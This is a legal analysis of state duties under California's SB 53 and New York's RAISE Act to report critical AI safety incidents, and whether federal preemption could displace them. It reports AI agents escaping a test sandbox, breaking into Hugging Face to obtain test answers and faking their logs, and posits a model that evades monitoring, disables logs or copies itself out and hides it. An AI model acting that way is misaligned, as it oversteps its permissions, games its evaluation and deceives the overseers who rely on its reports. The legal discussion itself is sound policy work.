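# State duties to report critical AI safety incidents under federal preemption clauses

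## What California and New York require to be reported, and how federal law can displace it

California and New York each require companies that build the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents involving those models to a state office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

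Federal law can override state laws like these, which lawyers call preemption. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have put forward a series of texts that would displace state AI laws, each worded differently. As of early December 2026, none is known to have become law. Each text's effect on a reporting duty (a legal duty to give information to a government body) would depend on its wording and on exactly what the state requires a company to do. The state's requirement is easy to get wrong because "incident reporting" is a loose name for several duties with different triggers and recipients.

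### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both laws apply to frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches California's definitions nearly word for word, and both states list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

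- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

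That list relies on the term "catastrophic risk," which is defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not cover expert help with an ordinary bomb, however deadly, or risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

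These definitions apply whether or not the developer has released the model. The risk can arise from "development, storage, use, or deployment", and only deployment involves making the model available to outsiders. The incident reporting form also includes an item for whether the incident was associated with internal use. A federal clause about "development" alone, or "use" alone, would therefore cover only part of the state duties. The duty may not cover a partly trained model, though, because a model counts as a frontier *model* only once its training has passed the threshold, even though a company counts as a frontier *developer* once it has started training.

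The threshold for mandatory reporting is high. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether this was reportable. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require kinds of harm that did not occur, which leaves deception. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that the exception for evaluations did not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skill, not an attack on a real company. Showing a materially increased catastrophic risk was harder, because the financial damage was limited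 and no one was injured.

California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. His statement is neither a regulation nor a court ruling, and it predates some of the evidence. Later that month the nonprofit evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. It is still a matter of judgment whether that finding also shows a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. But Snow's office receives the reports, so a developer deciding whether to file would have reason to take its interpretation seriously.

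California's reporting duty may widen. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to produce recommendations by November 16 on expanded incident reporting and other matters, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Three separate duties to give information

California and New York require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report every critical safety incident involving its frontier models. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies the New York office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

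In both states, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena fairly complain that this is very little information, because a developer need not explain how it detected the problem, how long it took to respond or whether the danger has passed. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, though officials may share them with other government bodies.

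The two states' reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point. A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, a term the statute does not define. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The natural reading is that the earlier of the two starts the deadline, since otherwise a company could extend it by delaying its conclusion. A developer that investigates for three weeks before reaching a conclusion might still be on time in California but would probably be late in New York.

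Separately from the incident report, a developer must send an emergency notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm. The wording is the same in both states. The notice can go to a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction instead of the office that handles AI, and on its face the wording could include a federal agency. Each state's deadline for the incident report is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the notice replaces the report or only that it comes first. Since the two may go to different bodies for different purposes, a careful developer would send both.

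Only large frontier developers must submit an internal-use summary, which covers any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It is due every three months by default. A California developer may set another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* shows that California developers submit the summary through the same portal as the incident report.

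Companies must submit the internal-use summary on a schedule, whether or not an incident has occurred, and it covers what might go wrong inside a company that is building and testing its own systems. For both reasons, a federal clause that bars states from regulating AI development is more likely to displace the summary than to displace the incident report. The emergency notice is probably the least likely to be displaced, because it closely resembles a duty to call the police about a danger to life.

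In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the same ceiling for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again for large frontier developers only. Missing an emergency notice or an internal-use summary carries the same penalties. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold, such as a young company with a huge training budget and few customers, must therefore report incidents but faces no penalty under either of these provisions for failing to do so.

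New York goes further in two ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's full text, authorizes the new office to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only basic facts such as ownership, addresses and contacts. But because developers must file it before they can build or run a model, a court could more easily treat this requirement as regulation of AI development than it could a duty to report an incident after it happens.

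### Three test incidents

Three invented incidents help to show how the duties divide, and they can serve as tests for each federal text.

In the *chemical attack*, a released model gives expert help to people who make and release a nerve agent, killing 60 people. In the *hidden deception*, an unreleased model used only by the company's staff deceives its developer during ordinary work to evade monitoring, and nobody is harmed. In the *weight theft*, thieves copy the weights of a fully trained model before its release, and someone is injured as a result.

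Suppose in each case that the developer is large and that some of the work on the model takes place in New York. The second condition is needed because the RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in that state. SB 53 has no matching limit.

| | Chemical attack | Hidden deception | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, California | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, within 15 days |
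| Incident report, New York | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours, on the same condition | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Emergency notice, both states | Only if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | No, on these facts | Only if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Internal-use summary, both states | No | Not by itself, but the next summary must cover any assessment the developer makes of the risk | No |

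The chemical attack is reportable because of the weapon. If the attackers had used rifles and the model had helped them plan, the attack would not have been a critical safety incident, even with 60 deaths, unless the model had also evaded someone's control or acted on its own. Even with a nerve agent, a developer might argue that it need not report because its model gave the attackers nothing they could not have found in a library. The reporting period also starts only once the developer knows enough about the attack, which might be months later, when investigators recover the killers' chat logs.

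The hidden deception is the least certain of the three to be reportable, for the same reason that ruled out the Hugging Face case. A model that quietly switches off a log to finish a coding task faster has arguably deceived its developer, but it is hard to say that this demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that copies itself to an outside server and covers its tracks comes much closer. To test the federal texts, this section assumes that the deception is of this graver kind and that both states require a report. The incident is a demanding test because everything reportable about it happened inside the company while it was building and using its own model. The state would also learn the most from a report of this incident, since nobody outside the company would otherwise know about it.

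Theft of a frontier model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident in either state, even if the thieves work for a hostile government. It becomes one only if it results in injury. If the weights are stolen in March and someone is injured as a result in June, the developer's duty to report arises in June at the earliest, and only once the developer learns of the connection. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable without any harm, and it is hard to see what a state gains by waiting for an injury. The developer also does not have to cover the theft in an internal-use summary, because the risk comes from outsiders' use of the model rather than its own.

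If the developer in these examples had revenue below $500 million, it would owe the same incident reports and emergency notices but no internal-use summaries.

### A duty about conduct, for comparison

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also contain conduct rules, which govern how a company must build, test, secure or release a model. The clearest example is the duty of a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own safety framework, a document it must publish describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company.

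The states let companies decide most of what their disclosures contain. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks while trusting companies to design their own risk management. That is a fair account of the law's purpose, and one that defenders of the state laws would want a court to hear, but it understates how strictly the framework duty binds companies. If a company publishes a promise not to release a model above some level of capability without certain safeguards, then releases it without them, it breaks state law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

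A developer whose model weights were stolen could meet its reporting duty in full by submitting the four required items on time, even if it changed nothing about its security. The framework duty would require it to have protected the weights as it had promised. The same theft can therefore put a company in breach of one duty but not the other, and a federal law could displace the framework duty while leaving the reporting duty in place.

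Reporting duties are not perfectly separate from conduct rules, though. A developer might argue that it cannot report what it does not detect, so a reporting duty in practice forces it to monitor its models in certain ways. This argument is fairly weak against the incident report, because California's deadline runs from discovery and New York's from a determination or knowledge of enough facts, so neither state's reporting section requires developers to look for incidents. The argument is stronger against the internal-use summary, whose contents depend on a conduct rule. A company with no assessments has nothing to summarize, but the framework must describe how the company assesses internal risks, and the company must do what the framework describes. If a federal law displaced the framework duty, the duty to send summaries might survive with much less to put in them.

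### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes the Constitution and federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law prevails. Federal regulations can displace state law as statutes can, but bills and drafts do not have this effect.

Congress can displace state law explicitly through a preemption clause, for example one that forbids states to enforce any law "regulating" a certain product. Lawyers call this express preemption. Such a clause often comes with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that stay in force, such as criminal law or consumer protection. A court would therefore have to decide whether the preemption clause covers a state reporting duty and, if so, whether the savings clause exempts it.

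Federal law can also displace state law without a preemption clause, which is called implied preemption. Sometimes federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. More often, state and federal law conflict. A company may find it impossible to obey both, as it would if a federal rule classified the details of an incident that New York required it to report within 72 hours. A state law may also be an obstacle to what Congress wanted. For example, a federal program might encourage developers to report near misses by promising to keep the reports from other regulators. A state duty to report the same events could undo that promise, even though a company could easily comply with both laws.

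Federal law can preempt part of a state law and leave the rest in force. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and both states' laws are severable, meaning that if one provision is struck down, the others can survive. A court could strike out the framework duty and keep the incident report, or keep only the emergency notice. Both laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule the state has designated for that purpose.

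For much of the past century, courts favored states in close preemption cases. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court started from the assumption that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers, such as protecting health and safety, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Where this presumption against preemption applies, if a clause could equally well mean "rules on how to build a model" or "any rule that mentions a model", the court picks the narrower meaning and the state's incident-reporting requirement survives.

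States can no longer count on the presumption against preemption where Congress has written an express preemption clause. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the federal bankruptcy code displaced a Puerto Rico law that let the island's public utilities restructure their debts. A provision of the code bars states from imposing such arrangements on unwilling creditors. Because that provision was an express preemption clause, the Court wrote that it would "not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and would look to the clause's plain wording instead.

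Lower courts disagree about how broadly that applies. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit kept the presumption in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a case about an allegedly defective hip implant, reasoning that *Franklin* had not concerned a field that states traditionally regulate. California and New York could make the same argument, since public safety is among the most traditional state concerns. Their opponents would reply that no one has traditionally regulated frontier AI. Neither state would be wise to rest its case on the presumption, so the exact words of each federal text matter a great deal.

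Federal law can displace a state law even when the preemption clause does not cover it. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda under local law for negligent design. The federal car safety statute had a clause preempting state safety standards that differed from federal ones, and a savings clause preserving common-law liability. The Supreme Court read the two together and decided that the preemption clause did not cover Geier's suit, but she still lost, five to four. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems, with airbags phased in gradually, and a legal duty to install an airbag in that car would have obstructed that plan. The majority held that neither clause prevented the ordinary rules of implied preemption from applying.

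A court could likewise set aside a state duty to report incidents for undermining a federal reporting system with its own deadlines and promises of confidentiality, even if the duty fell outside a ban on "regulating" AI models or squarely within a savings clause. But an argument like the one that defeated Geier's claim requires a federal plan for the state law to obstruct. If Congress bans state regulation without creating a reporting system, a company that wants to avoid the duty has to rely mainly on the wording of the ban.

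## How courts treated state reporting duties under earlier federal laws, 2000 to 2016

Federal court decisions from 2000 to 2016 give little support to the idea that a state reporting duty should survive federal preemption more easily than a conduct rule. The reasoning behind that idea is that a state seems to intrude less on a company by asking to hear about an accident than by dictating how the company builds its product. In that period, federal courts ruled on five state duties to give information, which concerned oil tankers, railyards, health plans (twice) and medical devices. They held that federal law preempted three of the five, and in none of those three cases did the court treat the duty more leniently because it required only information.

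### Where a federal agency already collects the reports

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Washington State wrote its own safety rules for tankers. One of them required operators to report collisions, groundings, fires, spills, steering failures and near misses anywhere in the world. Operators also had to report incidents from the five years before they filed a spill prevention plan with the state. Each report had to give the date, place and weather, name the government agencies the operator had already told, briefly analyze any known causes, and describe what the operator had done to prevent a recurrence. California and New York require less of AI developers, since neither state makes them report causes or remedies.

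Intertanko, a trade association of tanker owners and operators, sued to block the rules. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld all of them except one on navigation and towing equipment. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court reversed that decision and struck down the casualty reporting rule along with three conduct rules, on crew training, English proficiency and the number of people keeping watch.

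The Court found the reporting rule preempted on different grounds from the other three. Those three rules governed conduct on subjects that federal law leaves to the Coast Guard alone, including the design, operation and manning of tankers. For the reporting rule, Kennedy relied on a separate statute rather than arguing that reporting accidents is part of operating a ship. That statute directs the Coast Guard to "prescribe regulations on the marine casualties to be reported and the manner of reporting". He cited no clause that expressly displaced state reporting rules, but concluded from the existence of the federal reporting system that Congress meant the Coast Guard's rules to be "the sole source of a vessel's reporting obligations" on those matters.

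*Locke* slightly supports the intuition about reporting duties, because the Court did not read a list of conduct subjects to include reporting. But Washington's reporting requirement was still preempted because a federal agency was already collecting its own reports.

The state argued that its rule was harmless because it resembled the federal one. Kennedy replied that federal law can displace even a state rule that mirrors it. He cited *Sinnot v. Davenport* (1859), in which the Court stopped Alabama from making shipowners supply certain information before operating in its waters, even though federal law required the same information. Alabama's rule was much like the RAISE Act's requirement that developers file a disclosure statement in advance. But the ships in *Sinnot* held federal licenses, and AI developers need no federal license to build a model.

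Kennedy also considered the reporting rule a significant burden. A ship's master who calls at many ports can easily break a local law without knowing it exists, and Washington's rule governed what operators did far outside the state. He wrote that the presumption against preemption does not apply in an area with "a history of significant federal presence", and Congress had been regulating ships since 1789. States defending AI laws have a stronger argument on this point, because Congress has no comparable history of regulating AI.

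*Locke* also shows how a savings clause can fail to protect a state reporting duty. The Court read the savings clause in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 narrowly, although the clause preserved the states' power to impose additional "requirements" relating to the discharge of oil, which seems to cover a duty to report a spill. The Court gave two reasons. Congress had put the clause in the part of the Act about liability and compensation, while the provision on casualty reports was in a later part. The clause also limited only the effect of "this Act" and two other named laws, so it did not limit the older shipping statutes that displaced Washington's rules. A savings clause in an AI bill could fail to protect a state's duty to report incidents for either reason, even if its wording is broad.

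The Court left Washington's remaining rules to the lower courts. One required a tanker to give the state 24 hours' notice before entering its waters and to report any condition that endangered the ship or the marine environment. Kennedy had accepted that states may respond to the peculiarities of their own waters where the Coast Guard has not acted on the subject. Requiring a warning that a damaged ship is approaching Puget Sound fits that description much better than requiring a five-year accident history. The closest equivalent in the AI laws is the emergency notice, which also concerns an immediate danger.

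### Where the federal clause is broad

Ten years after *Locke*, the Ninth Circuit struck down two state reporting duties without identifying any federal report they duplicated. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in part of Southern California, had adopted three rules on idling trains. One limited emissions, and the other two required railyard operators to file reports or face penalties. Two railroads and their trade association sued under a 1995 federal law that largely deregulated the rail industry. Its preemption clause makes federal remedies exclusive "with respect to regulation of rail transportation".

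Courts had already held that the clause preempts state laws that in effect manage or govern rail transportation, but not generally applicable laws that do not unreasonably burden railroads, such as a ban on dumping waste. In *Association of American Railroads v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), Judge Susan Graber wrote that the clause preempted all three rules because they applied "exclusively and directly to railroad activity".

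Graber dealt with the order to cut emissions and the order to report them in a single sentence. She did not ask whether a duty to report a locomotive's emissions "governs" a railroad in the way that a limit on them does, and the opinion records no argument that the reports deserved separate treatment. California could fairly say that the Ninth Circuit has never considered the point. Still, the decision binds federal trial courts in California, and a judge there would have to distinguish it to uphold a reporting duty.

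The opinion left local regulators one way to save their rules, which was to have the federal Environmental Protection Agency approve them as part of California's clean air plan. The rules would then have the force of federal law, and a court would try to reconcile them with the railroad statute. The district had not yet obtained that approval. A state could use a similar procedure for AI only if an AI statute created one.

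The Supreme Court examined reporting duties much more closely in a case about health data. Vermont required insurers and other health care payers to submit detailed records of the claims they paid, for a database used to study cost and quality. Almost 20 states had such databases or were building them. The insurer Liberty Mutual ran a health plan for more than 80,000 employees, former employees and family members, about 137 of them in Vermont, and paid the claims itself. Vermont exempted payers covering fewer than 200 people, but the plan's outside administrator, Blue Cross, served several thousand Vermonters, so it had to report. When Vermont subpoenaed the records and threatened fines of up to $2,000 a day, Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to hand over the plan's data and sued.

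Its claim rested on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, the main federal law on employers' benefit plans. ERISA displaces all state laws insofar as they "relate to any employee benefit plan". Read literally, that phrase could cover nearly any state law, so the Court had long since narrowed it. ERISA still displaces some state laws, including those that govern "a central matter of plan administration" or interfere with administering plans uniformly across the country.

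Kennedy's majority opinion in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) held that Vermont's law both intruded on a central matter of plan administration and interfered with nationally uniform plan administration. ERISA protects employees largely through oversight and paperwork, rather than by guaranteeing particular benefits. Plans must describe their terms to members, file annual financial reports with the Secretary of Labor and keep records to support those reports, and violators can face civil and criminal liability. Because reporting was a core part of ERISA, Kennedy concluded that Vermont's demand for data was "a direct regulation of a fundamental ERISA function".

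Vermont raised several defenses that a state would also want to use for an AI incident reporting law. It said that Liberty Mutual had not shown that reporting cost it anything. The Court answered that a plan can sue before many states have burdened it. Vermont also said that its database served public health, while ERISA addressed mismanaged funds and unpaid benefits. Kennedy thought that neither this difference in purpose nor the states' traditional power over health mattered. He wrote that even "parallel" duties from several states could waste money and expose plans to liability. The Secretary of Labor could exempt plans from federal reporting and might be able to require data like Vermont's, and the Court held that such choices belonged to federal officials.

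Two of the eight justices dissented in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2016). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued that the majority had failed to distinguish between kinds of reporting. In her view, federal reports were meant to show whether a plan was sound and paid what it owed, while Vermont collected data on the care its residents received and none on plans' finances. She would have held that federal law displaced only those state reporting rules that served the same purposes as the federal ones. She also stressed that Vermont's law applied to everyone who paid for health care and did not single out ERISA plans.

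Ginsburg was persuasive about the burden. Blue Cross already had the data, apparently supplied it without protest for other employers' plans, and needed only to put it in the state's format. The federal government said in a brief that, without evidence, the supposed burden was "not obvious, or even particularly plausible." The harm to Vermont was easier to see, since employers who paid their own claims accounted for about 20% of the database. The majority did not really dispute this. It held that the burden on this particular plan did not matter because Congress had wanted a single national system.

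It is less certain how far *Gobeille* extends beyond benefit plans. In a concurring opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas called ERISA's clause perhaps "the most expansive express pre-emption provision in any federal statute" and doubted that Congress had the constitutional power to enact it. A company that relied on *Gobeille* to avoid reporting an AI incident would need a federal clause about as broad as ERISA's, or at least a federal law in which reporting was as important as it is in ERISA.

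### Reports that serve another law

Both of the reporting duties that survived in these years depended on another law. One was in Michigan, which in 2011 imposed a 1% tax on health insurance claims to help fund Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Anyone who paid or processed claims, including for ERISA plans, had to file quarterly returns and keep records. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the tax in 2014. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Gobeille*, and in July 2016 the appeals court reached the same result.

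Judge Karen Nelson Moore's opinion in *Self-Insurance Institute of America, Inc. v. Snyder* (2016) confined *Gobeille* to state laws that regulate reporting directly. She wrote that the thrust of Michigan's law was "to collect taxes—not to amass data". She built on a remark in *Gobeille* that the analysis might differ for a tax whose enforcement requires incidental reporting. If ERISA preempted even incidental reporting, a state could not ask a benefit plan for a property tax return. Michigan also required little paperwork. For instance, administrators could use the home addresses already in their files to determine which patients lived in the state. The Supreme Court then let the decision stand, according to the *National Law Review*'s *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal to Michigan Tax Health Insurance Plans*.

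That distinction does not help a state defend AI incident reports, because their whole purpose is to gather information. The state seems to have a better case for the internal-use summary, which it could call incidental to the framework duty. But Michigan's returns survived because the tax did, so if a federal law displaced the framework duty, the state could no longer defend the summary as incidental to it.

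States would be more likely to succeed if they demanded information under laws that Congress does not preempt. After the chemical attack, a prosecutor investigating 60 deaths could seek the developer's records, and *Snyder* suggests that even a broad federal preemption clause might not block the request. This would not help in the hidden deception scenario, where nobody outside the company knows there is anything to investigate.

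The other surviving duty was at issue in a lawsuit over a medical device. In 2000 a surgeon implanted a Medtronic pain pump in Richard Stengel's abdomen, and in 2005 the device left him permanently paraplegic. Stengel and his wife alleged that by then Medtronic knew of dangers and had not reported them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as federal rules required. The FDA found out when it inspected a Medtronic facility in late 2006 and early 2007, and the company recalled the pump in 2008. The Stengels sued for negligence under Arizona law. Medtronic cited a federal clause that bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

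In *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2013), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed, but the two opinions, by Judges William Fletcher and Paul Watford, show that the ruling was narrow. Watford wrote that the federal clause would have barred a claim that Medtronic should have warned doctors directly, because FDA rules allowed such warnings but did not require them. The Stengels argued instead that Medtronic should have reported to the FDA, which federal law already required. Arizona law therefore added a penalty for breaking the federal duty but no duty of its own. This claim was harder to prove, since the Stengels would have to show that a report to the FDA would have reached Richard's doctors in time.

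Some courts have been less receptive to such claims. In *Buckman* (2001), the Supreme Court barred suits that accused a company of defrauding the FDA during the approval of a device, because it held that federal law governs dealings between a federal agency and the companies it regulates. Medtronic argued that *Buckman* also barred a suit over missing FDA reports. Fletcher and Watford disagreed, because Arizona had its own long-standing duty to warn people of dangerous products. The Fifth and Seventh Circuits had allowed similar claims. In 2010, however, the Eighth Circuit rejected failure-to-warn claims over the wires of a heart device, because some would have required extra warnings and others rested on federal law alone and so were barred under *Buckman*. Fletcher saw no real conflict with that ruling, because he thought the Eighth Circuit had not considered a state duty that paralleled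 a federal one. Medtronic argued that the circuits were clearly split and asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. SCOTUSblog's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Stengel* records that the Court declined in June 2014.

*Stengel* is a limited precedent for state incident reporting because it concerned reports to a federal agency, not to Arizona officials. If Congress required AI developers to report incidents to a federal office and barred different or additional state requirements, New York might still, on *Stengel*'s reasoning, hold a developer liable for failing to file the federal report. But it probably could not require a separate report to the state within 72 hours. Congress used very similar words for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court enforced them strictly in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

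### When Congress names reporting itself

None of the preemption clauses so far mentions reports, but Congress addressed them explicitly in the federal law on transporting hazardous materials. Under the U.S. Code, a state rule on certain listed subjects is void if it is "not substantively the same as" the federal rule. One of those subjects is the "written notification, recording, and reporting" of accidental releases during transport.

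The Department of Transportation rules on whether the statute preempts particular state and local requirements. Louisiana had required both an immediate telephone call and a written report after an incident. RSPA's *Louisiana Requirements for Hazardous Materials Incident Notification*, a November 2004 ruling on an application by ATOFINA Chemicals, concluded that federal law preempted the written report but not the telephone call. RSPA was then the agency in charge. The *Preemption Chart* (2022) from its successor, PHMSA, lists a ruling that federal law also preempted Broward County, Florida's requirement of written notice of a release.

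The word "written" in the statute separates the two duties. This distinction also makes practical sense, because a fire crew needs to know at once what is leaking from a truck, while a form filed later mostly repeats what the carrier must tell the federal government. In 2012, as an amendment note in the U.S. Code shows, Congress extended the clause to other written incident reporting "involving State or local emergency responders in the initial response". A state therefore cannot defend a written reporting requirement on the ground that firefighters attended the scene.

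An agency made these rulings, so they carry less authority than the court decisions. They also concern hazardous shipments, where the case for uniform paperwork is strong. Congress's 2005 findings, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2017), put the number of these shipments at about 1.2 million a day. Reportable AI incidents should be far rarer, because California and New York set a high threshold for reporting.

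If Congress wrote a similar clause for AI, a state could still demand an immediate call after the chemical attack if more people were about to die. It could not demand the written incident report unless its rule matched a federal one in substance. The hidden deception poses no imminent danger, so no call would be required and the state would receive no notice.

### How far the reasoning carries over to AI

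Courts reached different results depending on the wording of the federal law, the role of reporting in the federal scheme, and what the state rule targeted.

| State duty | Federal wording | Did federal law already require reports? | Was the duty aimed only at the regulated industry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker accident reports (Washington) | Coast Guard decides which casualties ships report, and how | Yes | Yes | Fell |
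| Railyard emissions reports (Southern California) | Federal remedies for "regulation of rail transportation" are exclusive | None cited | Yes | Fell |
| Health claims data (Vermont) | Displaces laws that "relate to" benefit plans | Yes, mainly on plan finances | No | Fell for ERISA plans |
| Tax returns on health claims (Michigan) | Same as for Vermont | Yes, mainly on plan finances | No | Survived |
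| Liability for not reporting device dangers (Arizona) | Nothing "different from, or in addition to" federal requirements | Yes, the same report | No | Survived |
| Hazardous release reports (Louisiana) | State rules on written reports must match federal ones in substance | Yes | Yes | Written report fell, telephone call survived |

The breadth of the federal wording applies most directly to AI, because judges can compare preemption clauses across industries. An AI clause that used ERISA's "relate to" would cover a state incident-reporting duty on almost any ordinary reading. But courts narrowed those words for benefit plans by considering ERISA's purpose, and a law that only blocked state AI rules would give judges much less evidence of purpose. They might apply "relate to" almost literally, or they might decide that Congress was worried about conflicting demands on how companies build models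 and leave a duty to file a four-item report in place.

A narrower word such as "regulate" would help the states, though less than they might hope. Kennedy called Vermont's reporting law "direct regulation", and Graber put emissions reports in the same category as emissions limits. The states' best reply is that Vermont's law governed the administration of benefit plans, and under ERISA, filing reports is a large part of that work. Filing a report after a model has deceived its developer is not part of building the model in the same sense. I think this distinction is right, but neither opinion adopts it, and a judge who wanted to treat any compulsory report as regulation could quote both.

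In *Gobeille*, it mattered a great deal that reporting was central to the federal scheme under ERISA. That factor hardly matters for AI today, because there is no federal scheme. If Congress passed an AI law made up mostly of disclosure duties, modeled on SB 53, reporting would be central to that law too. A state incident reporting duty could then be more vulnerable to preemption than a state rule about, say, securing model weights. Ginsburg's dissent suggests that a state might respond by showing that its reports serve a different purpose from the federal ones. But that argument lost in *Gobeille*, and it would be harder to make for AI, since state and federal offices would probably both want incident reports in order to prevent catastrophes.

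The main ground of *Locke* also does not apply when there is no federal incident report, because a developer cannot claim that a federal agency is the sole source of its reporting duties if no agency has imposed any. Kennedy noted, however, that federal inaction can displace state law when officials with the authority to act have decided that no rule is appropriate. An agency that Congress empowered to collect AI incident reports might therefore preempt state reporting duties by deliberately declining to collect them. An agency's inaction should not have that effect if Congress never authorized it to collect the reports.

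A federal reporting requirement would not always hurt the states, however. Under wording like that in *Stengel* or the hazardous materials law, a state duty can survive only if it matches a federal one, and a federal reporting requirement would give the states something to match. If there were no federal rule, a literal reading of such clauses would forbid every state reporting duty, because each would be "in addition to" federal requirements even though none existed. The FDA read the device clause more narrowly in a regulation that Fletcher quotes, under which federal law displaces a state requirement only where the federal government has set specific requirements. AI developers and state attorneys general would dispute which reading applies.

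The states' case is weakest on whether the duty singles out one industry, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers, much as the railyard rules applied to railroads. If a federal AI law spared only state laws of general application, the incident reporting duty would have little claim to the exemption. Even the emergency notice binds only those developers. A state could extend that notice to any business that learns of an imminent threat to life. That might be a sensible precaution, though Vermont's experience shows that a law of general application can still be preempted if the federal clause is broad enough.

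The objection in *Locke* to reports about events elsewhere also applies to AI incident reports, but unevenly. A large AI company is less likely to make an innocent mistake than a ship's master arriving at an unfamiliar port, because it has lawyers to track each state's deadlines. Geographic reach is a more serious problem for California's SB 53 than for New York's RAISE Act, because only the RAISE Act requires a link to the state. Unless a court read such a limit into SB 53, California could demand a report about a deception that took place entirely inside a company in Texas.

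## The 2025 moratorium: does an incident report "regulate" an AI model?

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Donald Trump called his "big, beautiful bill", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A short passage in the bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal AI rules to replace them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, and no federal agency was collecting AI incident reports that a state duty could duplicate or obstruct. Whether the moratorium would have blocked the two laws' reporting duties therefore depends almost entirely on its wording.

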